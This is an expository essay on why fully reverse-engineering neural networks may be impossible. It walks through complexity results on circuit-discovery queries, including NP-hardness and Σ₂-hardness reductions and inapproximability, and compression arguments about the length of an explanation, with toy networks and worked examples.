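# Complexity and compression arguments against fully reverse-engineering neural networks

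## What full reverse-engineering asks for, and two arguments that it cannot be had

Fully reverse-engineering a neural network means producing an understandable account of how it works internally that covers all of its behaviour. This is the most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. There are two arguments that full reverse-engineering is impossible for a large model. The first is that finding the explanation would take too long. It draws on computational complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve a problem. The second, from the theory of data compression, is that a complete explanation would be nearly as long as the model and no easier to understand.

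### Why having the weights is not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, its neurons, which stand in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer before it puts out, multiplies each of them by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products along with one more number (a bias), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others as they are. For a whole layer at once the computation is

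hᵢ = relu(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ),

where hᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, Wᵢ the table of weights and bᵢ the list of biases. Developers choose how many layers and neurons there are. They do not choose the weights: a training procedure adjusts those again and again until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer, which contains layers of this kind.

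Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. Its middle layer has two neurons, A = relu(x + y) and B = relu(x + y − 1), and its output is A − 2B. The network has six weights and two biases. A reader who has those eight numbers can compute any output and may still not see the simple rule that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron A counts the ones. Neuron B is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting 2B then brings the output from 2 to 0.

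Nobody has that sentence for the networks people use. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that engineers understand those lines well. After training, the network has millions of weights. In one sense the weights are a complete description, since anyone can use them to compute what the network does, but nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at them. Today's large models have billions of weights or more. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares creating such models to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

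Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, but still do not understand it. Some people see this access as a reason for optimism. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *on optimism for interpretability*, describes everything inside a model as "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reasons that closed, deterministic systems we built ourselves ought to be easier to understand than living ones. But Adolfi and van Rooij, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that finding which part of a network suffices for a given behaviour is intrinsically hard, even with a complete map of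 the network and no limits on observing or perturbing it.

Neurons also make poor units of explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and cars. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A space with n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The concepts interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers therefore look for these directions, called features, and often use them instead of neurons as their units. Amodei reports that Anthropic found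 over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The components may be neurons, features or larger parts. In Amodei's example, when a user asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together trigger one for Austin.

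Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means switching off components and seeing whether the output changes. In the small network above, setting neuron B to zero has these effects.

| Inputs x, y | A | B | Output of the network | Output with B at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's output when run without the other components. The circuit through A is sufficient for the input 1, 0, but not for the whole network, because it fails when both inputs are 1. A claim is local if it covers one input or a fixed finite set of inputs, and global if it covers every possible input. A researcher can check a global claim by hand when there are four possible inputs, but not when the inputs are twenty-word prompts drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words,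 because there are about 10⁹⁴ of them.

Whether a circuit counts as sufficient also depends on how one switches a component off. Many researchers set the component to its average value instead of zero. The average of B over the four inputs is 0.25, and with B fixed there, the output for 1, 0 becomes 0.5. The circuit through A then no longer reproduces the network exactly on this input, though it seemed sufficient when B was set to zero. A well-posed question about circuits has to specify such details. A circuit query is a precisely stated request for a circuit with a given property, such as "Does this network have a sufficient circuit of at most 500 neurons for this input?"

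### The ambition, and what it demands

Advocates have stated the goal in strong terms. Bereska and Gavves write that mechanistic interpretability aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal notation for algorithms, does. Amodei wants the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that the goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work", though he grants that this might not be possible. According to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, has predicted that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028.

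Many people in the field aim for less than full reverse-engineering. Amodei's target is for Anthropic's interpretability work to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, which a team could meet without explaining everything a model does. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work it can test on today's safety problems. According to Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead.

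Fully understanding a neural network requires a complete and correct account of it that a person can follow.

A complete account of a model covers every input. The Dallas circuit, however well tested, explains one prompt and perhaps some similar ones. A less ambitious goal is to answer particular questions about a model as they come up. A commenter on Gao's post objects that being certain of even one answer still requires examining the whole model, to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would overturn it.

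An explanation's correctness depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. A table listing the four input pairs and their outputs is behaviourally faithful to the small network but not explanatorily faithful, because nothing in it corresponds to A or B.

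The weights themselves meet both of these standards as well as anything could, but people can't follow them. What "following" an account requires is less settled than it looks. It could mean holding the whole account in mind, or being able to work through any given part with notes, tools and enough time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for such aids in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture that the field depends on, and don't argue that it is true. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", ideas that matter to the computation but that no effort could translate into human terms.

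### How hard a search can be

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with the size n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. They call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and write P for the class of such problems. If the work grows like 2ⁿ instead, each extra unit of input doubles the work.

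Suppose a host wants to know whether some half of the guests on a list all know one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since ten people form only 45 pairs. But the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the length of the list. Twenty guests form 184,756 different groups of ten, forty guests form about 138 billion groups of twenty, and a hundred guests form about 10²⁹ groups of fifty. Some methods are faster than trying every group, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every guest list.

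The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which, when the answer is yes, there is evidence (here, the group) that one can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, but nearly all work on intractability assumes that they differ. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, describe this assumption as a conjecture with extensive theoretical and empirical support. The host's problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P equals NP.

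To show that another problem is NP-hard, one uses a reduction, a fast translation from a problem already known to be hard. A reduction from guest lists to circuits would turn any guest list into a network that has a sufficient circuit of a certain size exactly when the list contains the group. Anyone with a fast method for finding circuits could then solve the host's problem quickly by translating it. Adolfi and colleagues construct a reduction of this kind to prove that some basic circuit queries are NP-hard. They pose the queries as yes-or-no questions, but finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard, because anyone who can find it can also say whether there is one below a given size.

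All of this is worst-case analysis, in which an algorithm counts as polynomial only if it is fast on every input, including the hardest. Many guest lists are easy. If everyone on the list knows everyone else, any half of them will do, and if nobody has more than two acquaintances, no large group will all know each other. A problem can be NP-hard and still have any number of easy cases like these. NP-hardness rules out any method that is always both fast and right, whether people, machines or both carry it out.

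Some questions seem to be harder still. Suppose the host asks for a seating plan that will work whichever of the guests turn up. A proposed plan is no longer quick to check, because n guests can turn up in 2ⁿ combinations. This question has the form "is there a plan that works for every turnout?", and computer scientists call the class of questions with this form Σ₂. The class Π₂ reverses the order, as in "for every turnout, is there a plan that works?", so the host may choose a new plan each time. Σ₂ and Π₂ make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further alternation of "there is" and "for every" adds a level. The first level contains NP, whose questions use only "there is", and co-NP, whose questions use only "for every". Most researchers believe that the levels are all distinct, though this too is unproved.

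A global circuit query fits the pattern, since it is the question of whether there is a small circuit that gives the network's output on every input. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) uses the hierarchy to classify a range of such queries.

### How short a description can be

The compression argument needs a measure of how much information something contains. Here are two strings of 32 digits:

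01010101010101010101010101010101

10110001110100001011011100100110

The upper string can be produced by the short instruction "write '01' sixteen times". The instruction would be only a few characters longer for a million-digit string of the same kind. The lower string is meant to look like a run of coin tosses. For a million real tosses, there is almost certainly no instruction much shorter than one that lists all the digits.

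The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this number by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages, so the choice hardly matters for large objects. Most strings have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Finding a short program proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex.

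The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. For a neural network, this can be well below the size of the weight file, because the file also specifies details that don't affect the function. For example, swapping neurons A and B in the small network, along with their weights, changes the file but not the function.

Understanding is linked to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose whole recorded motion follows from one equation and its starting conditions. They add that compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no more enlightening. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a policy of three rules is enough never to lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well,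 and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that any short list would leave out much that matters.

### The two arguments

The complexity argument is about finding the explanation.

1. To explain a network fully, someone must answer certain circuit queries about it, such as which is the smallest circuit that gives its output on every input.
2. No efficient algorithm answers these queries in general, that is, correctly for every network (assuming that P and NP differ).
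3. On a network with billions of weights, an inefficient algorithm would never finish.

Conclusion: large networks cannot be fully explained.

"Efficient" here means polynomial-time. Premise 2 is mathematical and rests on proofs about networks in general. Premise 1 is a claim about what explanation involves, and anyone who thinks a network can be explained without finding its smallest circuit, or without circuits at all, has no reason to accept it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the large networks people train are as hard to search as the general case.

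The complexity argument concerns the difficulty of finding an explanation, so it would not apply if someone handed over a finished one. The compression argument would still apply, because it concerns the explanation's size. It uses the notion of a completely faithful explanation, a text from which the network's exact behaviour can be recomputed by fixed rules.

1. A complete explanation of a network must be completely faithful, and so must carry all the information in the model.
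2. For a large trained network, this information is nearly as large as the weights.
3. Nobody can grasp a text of that length.

Conclusion: nobody can grasp a complete explanation of a large trained network.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the length in premise 3. A billion weights at two bytes each take up two billion bytes, which as ordinary text would fill a million pages at 2,000 characters per page. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about eleven years to read them once. A trillion weights would take a thousand times as long. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording give an early defence of it, arguing that most of what such a network contains comes from the world, and that much of the world contains too many particular details to compress.

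## Searching a network for circuits as a computational problem

The second premise of the complexity argument is that no efficient algorithm answers circuit queries correctly for every network. Most of the evidence comes from a paper on circuit discovery that Adolfi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They restated a range of circuit queries as exact computational problems and worked out how hard most of them are.

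Two shorter papers came before the 2025 paper. In 2023, Adolfi and van Rooij gave a hardness proof that also covers approximate answers, but they modelled networks as general graphs, with biological networks in mind. In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues turned to artificial networks and proved that the smallest sufficient circuit is hard to find, even approximately, both for one input and for all inputs. The 2025 paper covers many more queries and shows that a few are easy.

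All of its theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks of ReLU neurons. Inputs are lists of zeros and ones, and a final step turns any positive output into 1 and anything else into 0. A circuit's components are single neurons, and its size is the number of neurons it contains.

### Six circuit queries

The small network from the previous section is an example. Its middle neurons are A = relu(x + y) and B = relu(x + y − 1). The network computes A − 2B and now applies the final step, which gives an output of 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the input (1, 1). The table gives each query in its local form, for a single input. Removing a neuron means setting it to zero.

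| Query | What to find | Example in the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that give the network's output when run alone | For 1, 0: neuron A, with the input and output neurons |
| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | For 1, 0: neuron A |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | For 1, 1: neuron B, whose removal turns 0 into 1 |
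| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | For 1, 0: neuron B, which turns 1 into 0 when fixed at 1 |
| Patching | At most k neurons that produce a second input's output when they take the values they have on that second input | For 1, 0 with 1, 1 as the second input: neuron B |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a chosen set | For 1, 0 and k = 1: yes if the set is B alone, no if it also contains A |

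A small sufficient circuit comes closest to a short explanation, since it leaves out everything the behaviour does not need. Necessary circuits are useful to study because networks can be redundant. If two separate circuits each suffice for a behaviour, removing one of them may change nothing. A necessary circuit contains at least one neuron from each, so removing it always breaks the behaviour. A circuit meets the weaker ablation condition if removing it changes the output, even if removing more neurons would restore it.

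Clamping and patching address the objection that zero is an arbitrary value to set a neuron to. Patching also identifies neurons that someone could use to steer the network, and its local form can cover several known inputs at once. A robustness query measures how much redundancy supports a behaviour.

In the global form of each query, the condition must hold for every possible input. The only globally sufficient circuit in the small network is the whole network. Global ablation requires a set of neurons whose removal changes the output on every input. The small network has no such set, because it outputs 0 on the input (0, 0) no matter which neurons are removed.

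The queries in the table limit the circuit's size. One can also ask for the minimum circuit, which is the smallest of all, or for a minimal circuit, which stops working if one removes any group of its neurons. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate the difference in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six components. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are 1.

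| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The equal pairs cancel, so the network's output is x₂. Component v₁ alone gives the same output and is the minimum circuit. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ also gives x₂ on every input, and neither component can do so alone, so it is minimal although it is twice the minimum size. Removing any single component from the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. Someone who tests components one at a time could therefore stop at a circuit three times the minimum size.

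### How hard the queries are

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table shows where Adolfi and colleagues place the queries with a size limit.

| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Ablation, clamping, patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
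| Robustness | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard, in Π₂ |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

No polynomial-time algorithm solves any of these problems unless P equals NP.

The local sufficient circuit query is in NP because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once on the given input and comparing its output with the network's. Local robustness is in co-NP because a set of neurons whose removal changes the output is short evidence for a "no" answer. When the chosen set is the whole network, local robustness is the ablation query with "yes" and "no" swapped.

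The complexity of finding necessary circuits is harder to classify. Even for a single input, checking a proposed necessary circuit means comparing it with every sufficient circuit, and there may be exponentially many. The query has the form "is there a set of neurons such that every sufficient circuit overlaps it?", which puts it in Σ₂.

The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many groups of ten guests at a party all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues included counting because a rough search might find a sufficient circuit by chance if there were many of them. But counting is even harder, since anyone who could quickly solve every problem in #P could also quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

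### A guest list inside a network

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates, so the fact that a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons does not by itself make finding a circuit hard. Suppose a planner wants the cheapest set of roads that links twenty towns. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to link them without a loop, but the planner can find the cheapest quickly by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining road that doesn't close a loop. Showing that no such shortcut exists for circuits requires a reduction.

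Adolfi and colleagues start from the clique problem. This is the host's problem from the previous section, of deciding whether a guest list contains a group of a given size who all know one another. In an example with five guests, K, L, M, N and O, the host wants a group of three, and the pairs who know each other are KL, KM, LM, MN and NO. The reduction turns this list into a network with four layers.

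1. The first layer is a single input neuron.
2. The second layer has one neuron per guest. Each receives the input neuron's value with weight 1 and has no bias.
3. The third layer has one neuron per acquainted pair. It receives the values of its two guests with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its value is 1 if both guest neurons are at 1, and 0 if only one of them is.
4. The output neuron adds up the pair neurons and has a bias of −2. The final step then turns a positive sum into 1 and any other sum into 0.

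All other weights are zero. The bias is −2 so that the sum is 1 when the neurons for all three pairs in a group of three are active, and 0 when only two are.

The network has twelve neurons. On the input 1, all five guest neurons and all five pair neurons have the value 1, so the output neuron's sum is 5 − 2 = 3 and the output is 1. The circuit query is whether some circuit of at most eight neurons also outputs 1 on this input. The circuit must include the input and output neurons, which leaves room for six others.

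| Other neurons in the circuit | Active pair neurons | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| K, L, M, KL, KM, LM | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| L, M, N, LM, MN, KM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| M, N, O, MN, NO, LM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the neuron for KM is present but inactive, because it receives a 1 from M and nothing from K.

Only a group of three mutual acquaintances can pass the test. The output neuron needs at least three active pair neurons, and each of those needs both of its guests. Two guests form only one pair, so the circuit must contain at least three guests. The six places therefore hold exactly three pair neurons and three guest neurons. Three guests can supply three pairs only if they all know each other.

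If K and M had instead never met, the remaining acquaintances would form a chain, K–L–M–N–O, and any three links would involve at least four guests. The smallest sufficient circuit would then have nine neurons, so the answer to both the circuit query and the host's question would be "no".

The same construction works for any guest list. For a group of k guests, the output neuron's bias is −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1), and the circuit can have at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. If the host wants fifty out of a hundred guests, the network has at most 5,052 neurons, and the query is whether it has a sufficient circuit of at most 1,277. A computer can write down this network almost instantly, so the local query is NP-hard.

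The same construction shows that the global query is NP-hard too. The network has one input neuron, so the only possible inputs are 0 and 1. On input 0, every guest and pair neuron is at 0, and both the full network and any circuit taken from it output 0. A circuit that is right for input 1 is therefore right for every input. This doesn't yet show that the global query is harder than the local one.

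### Why "for every input" makes a query harder

A proposed circuit is much easier to check on one input than on all of them. For a network with n binary inputs, the obvious test takes one run to check a given input and 2ⁿ runs to cover all possible inputs. With a hundred binary inputs, that is about 10³⁰ runs, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second. A single input on which the circuit and the network disagree is enough to reject the circuit, but there is no known evidence of similar length that would always confirm a correct one.

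In symbols, with M for the network, C for a circuit within the size limit and x for an input, the two queries are:

- local: ∃C: C(x) = M(x), for a given x
- global: ∃C ∀x: C(x) = M(x)

The form of the global query proves only that it is no harder than the hardest problems in Σ₂, since a question with a complicated form can still be easy to answer. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is among the hardest with a different reduction, from a problem about lists of alternatives that cover every case.

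The statement "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday" is always true, and it stays true without the third alternative. The full problem has many alternatives, each combining three conditions, and together they are guaranteed to cover every case. Deciding whether some k of them would be enough is known to be Σ₂-hard.

The reduction builds a network whose inputs are the basic facts, such as whether it is raining, and which contains two neurons for each alternative. Another neuron blocks the output unless the circuit keeps all the neurons that represent the facts and their opposites, so the only choice is which alternatives to keep. Because the full list of alternatives covers every case, the whole network outputs 1 on every input. A circuit matches the network on every input exactly when its alternatives also cover every case, so a small enough circuit exists only if k alternatives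 are enough.

The local sufficient circuit query is NP-complete, so one can translate it efficiently into satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. Programs for solving satisfiability often work well in practice, even though the problem is NP-hard. The global query has no such translation unless the levels of the polynomial hierarchy coincide. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture a similar gap between the local and global versions of their other queries, and use it to help explain why circuits that pass tests on a dataset can fail elsewhere.

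Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that stay close to the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in the region. On standard vision models, their circuits stayed close to the network across such regions, while circuits found by testing sampled inputs failed under even tiny changes to the input. The guarantee applies only within the region, so it is much weaker than one covering all inputs.

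Both reductions also give a reason to doubt the first premise of the complexity argument, that explaining a network requires answering such queries. It is easy to state what the two networks do: the guest-list network outputs its input, and the other always outputs 1. Finding the smallest set of neurons that suffices for this behaviour is hard, but not every explanation needs that set.

### Keeping some quantities small

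Hard problems often become manageable because some quantity in them stays small. Suppose one method for finding k items among n takes 2ᵏ × n steps and another takes nᵏ. With k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the first method takes about a billion steps and the second takes 10⁶⁰. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has a method like the first, with a running time of at most f(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant and f depends only on k but may grow arbitrarily fast. Here k is called the parameter, and a problem can have several parameters at once.

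If the difficulty of finding a circuit came from, say, the depth of the network, developers could make the search easier by keeping their networks shallow. It would also help if the difficulty came from the size of the circuit, since researchers hope that a small part of a network produces each behaviour.

For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove that neither helps. The local and global queries are both W[1]-hard with all of the following as parameters together:

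- for the network: the number of layers, input neurons and output neurons, and the largest weight and bias
- for the circuit: the same quantities, and also its width and its total number of neurons

W[1] is a class of problems that is to fixed-parameter tractability what NP is to polynomial time. A W[1]-hard problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless every problem in W[1] is, which hardly anyone believes. The assumption that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable is separate from the assumption that P and NP differ.

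The guest-list network shows why the result holds. It has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight larger than 1, however long the list is. The output neuron's bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k, the number of guests in the group. A method for finding circuits whose running time was exponential only in these quantities would therefore find a group of k guests in time exponential only in k. The host's problem is W[1]-hard with k as its parameter, so there should be no such method.

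Limiting circuits to ten neurons makes the number of candidates polynomial in the size of the network, but a network with a million neurons still has about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten. W[1]-hardness implies that no search method can always avoid an exponent in its running time that grows with the size of the circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for necessary circuits, ablation, clamping, patching and robustness, with slightly different lists of parameters. Clamping stays hard even in networks with a single hidden layer.

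Finding a sufficient circuit is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of neurons in the network, or its depth and width together, because an algorithm can try every subset of neurons. A network with a thousand neurons has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so this tractability has no practical use. Other parameters might be more useful. Adolfi and colleagues tested natural choices, but any measurable property of a network could serve, and they suggest that experimenters look for properties that stay small in real networks.

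### Settling for a near-best circuit

A researcher may not need the smallest circuit if a slightly larger one is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider five ways of relaxing the size requirement and rule out all five for finding the smallest sufficient circuit, necessary circuit, ablation set, clamping set or patching set, in both local and global forms.

A method with an additive guarantee always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues used a padding argument to rule out efficient methods with this guarantee for sufficient circuits. Suppose an efficient method always came within ten neurons of the smallest circuit. One could run it on a larger network with eleven copies of the part that encodes the guest list, connected so that a circuit for the whole network has to solve every copy. The circuit it found would contain at most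 ten unnecessary neurons, so at least one copy would have none, and one could read the exact answer to the host's question from that copy.

A method with a multiplicative guarantee finds a circuit whose size is within some factor of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues' results on such guarantees differ between queries. For sufficient circuits, they rule out an approximation scheme, which is a family of efficient methods that come as close to the minimum as one likes (within 10%, within 1% and so on) in return for more computing time. Their proof does not rule out an efficient method with a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

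For necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the smallest possible size, even a factor of a thousand, under standard assumptions. The proof for ablation uses the problem of finding the fewest guests on a list such that everyone else on it knows at least one of them. It converts the guest list into a network in which the smallest set of neurons to remove has exactly as many members as the smallest such set of guests. An efficient ablation method that was never off by more than a factor of a thousand would therefore give an equally good method for the guests, and earlier work has shown that no such method exists under the same assumptions.

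The three probabilistic relaxations allow occasional failure:

- The method is always fast and gives the right answer in all but a small number of cases.
- The method is always fast and gives the right answer on any given case with high probability.
- The method always gives the right answer and is fast with high probability.

Adolfi and colleagues rule these out for all the queries that they prove hard, though they only sketch the proof, and it relies on further widely held conjectures about complexity classes. The relaxation that permits a small number of wrong answers limits the total number of errors a method may make among all the cases of a given size. Because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, a method that failed on one network in a hundred would exceed that limit, so the proof does not rule it out.

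All of these results are about circuits that match the network's output exactly. The additive and multiplicative guarantees allow slack only in the circuit's size. In practice, researchers usually accept a circuit whose output stays within some tolerance of the network's. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation of the output to future work, so their inapproximability theorems do not settle whether a small, roughly faithful circuit is easier to find.

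### What is easy, and what is still open

Adolfi and colleagues prove that a few queries are tractable. One is the search for "gnostic" neurons, which respond to a particular concept. The task is to find at least k neurons whose values reach a threshold on every input in a set that contains the concept and stay below it on every input in a set that doesn't. A researcher can run the network on all the inputs and list the neurons that qualify, which takes polynomial time. Local quasi-minimal circuits, which are faithful and contain at least one known neuron whose removal breaks them, can also be found in polynomial time. The same is true of the corresponding version of patching.

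Local robustness is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of neurons under test. Testing whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of twenty chosen neurons means trying about one million combinations. Each trial takes one run of the network, so the total computation grows only modestly with the size of the rest of the network. For the global form, this method also requires a small number of input neurons. Ten binary inputs give 1,024 possible inputs, which raises the total to about a billion runs. It is not known whether the global form is fixed-parameter tractable when only the number of neurons under test is small.

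Another open question is whether an efficient method can always find a minimal circuit of any size, meaning one that breaks whichever group of its neurons is removed, even for a single input. Hadad and colleagues come close with a procedure that goes through the components repeatedly, removes any that the circuit can do without, and stops when removing any one of the remaining components would break the circuit. On a network with n components, it needs on the order of n² checks. For a single input, each check is one run of the circuit, so the procedure takes polynomial time. It can still end at a circuit like v₁, v₂ and v₃ in the toy example, where two components could be removed together.

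Adolfi and colleagues also leave open the complexity of the global quasi-minimal and gnostic-neuron queries. They prove that global ablation, clamping and patching are NP-hard and belong to Σ₂, but not which of these bounds is closer to the true difficulty.

### From perceptrons to transformers

Transformer layers contain perceptrons, as well as attention heads that move information between positions in the text. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their results bear on searches for circuits of neurons in transformers. This is plausible because a problem that is hard in a special case is also hard in general. If a transformer's weights can be set so that attention contributes nothing and only the perceptrons affect the output, then a method that always found the smallest circuit of neurons in any transformer would also find it in perceptrons. Adolfi and colleagues do not write out this construction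 for a particular transformer. It would have to handle the connections that bypass each layer and activation functions other than ReLU.

The theorems apply less directly when the units are not neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers also use attention heads and the connections between them as units, depending on how fine-grained an account they want. A model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads, far too many to try one by one. But as the roads example shows, a large number of subsets doesn't prove that a search is hard. A claim that finding circuits of heads or features is intractable needs its own reduction.

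Two of the easy queries extend to transformers without a new theorem, because their methods only require running the model and reading or removing neurons. A researcher can list the neurons that respond to a concept on a given set of inputs, or test every combination of twenty neurons on one prompt, just as in a perceptron.

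## Explaining single decisions and checking claims about a network

Circuit queries concern a network's internal parts. Input queries concern only its inputs and outputs, such as why it refused someone a loan, or whether it could ever approve one for a person with no income. Computer scientists have classified the difficulty of many input queries, both for networks and for simple models. Comparing the two helps show how much of the difficulty is specific to networks.

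### Two ways to explain a decision

Suppose a lender's model looks at three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor. It approves the loan if the applicant has a job and at least one of the other two.

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values determine the decision, regardless of the other features. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

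| Job, savings, guarantor | Decision | Smallest sufficient reason | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | Approve | Has a job and savings | Lose the job, or lose the savings |
| 0, 1, 0 | Refuse | Has no job | Get a job |
| 0, 0, 0 | Refuse | Has no job | Get a job, and also savings or a guarantor |

The last applicant has another sufficient reason: lacking both savings and a guarantor. This reason is minimal, because neither fact is sufficient alone, but it is not the smallest sufficient reason.

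### Linear models, decision trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) introduced the complexity of such queries as a way to compare models. They wanted to know whether the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, as in the lender's rule, 2 × job + savings + guarantor ≥ 3. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch for each answer. The neural networks they studied are ReLU networks with binary inputs and a yes-or-no output, much like those in the circuit theorems.

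| Query | Linear models | Decision trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a counterfactual with at most k changes? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The second query is easy for linear models because their features can be ranked by how strongly each supports the decision. For the applicant with a job and savings, the job contributes 2 and the savings 1, while the missing guarantor counts against approval. To test whether two features are enough, one keeps the top two and gives the rest the values least favorable to the decision. The sum is still 3, so the two are enough. With the job alone, the sum could fall to 2.

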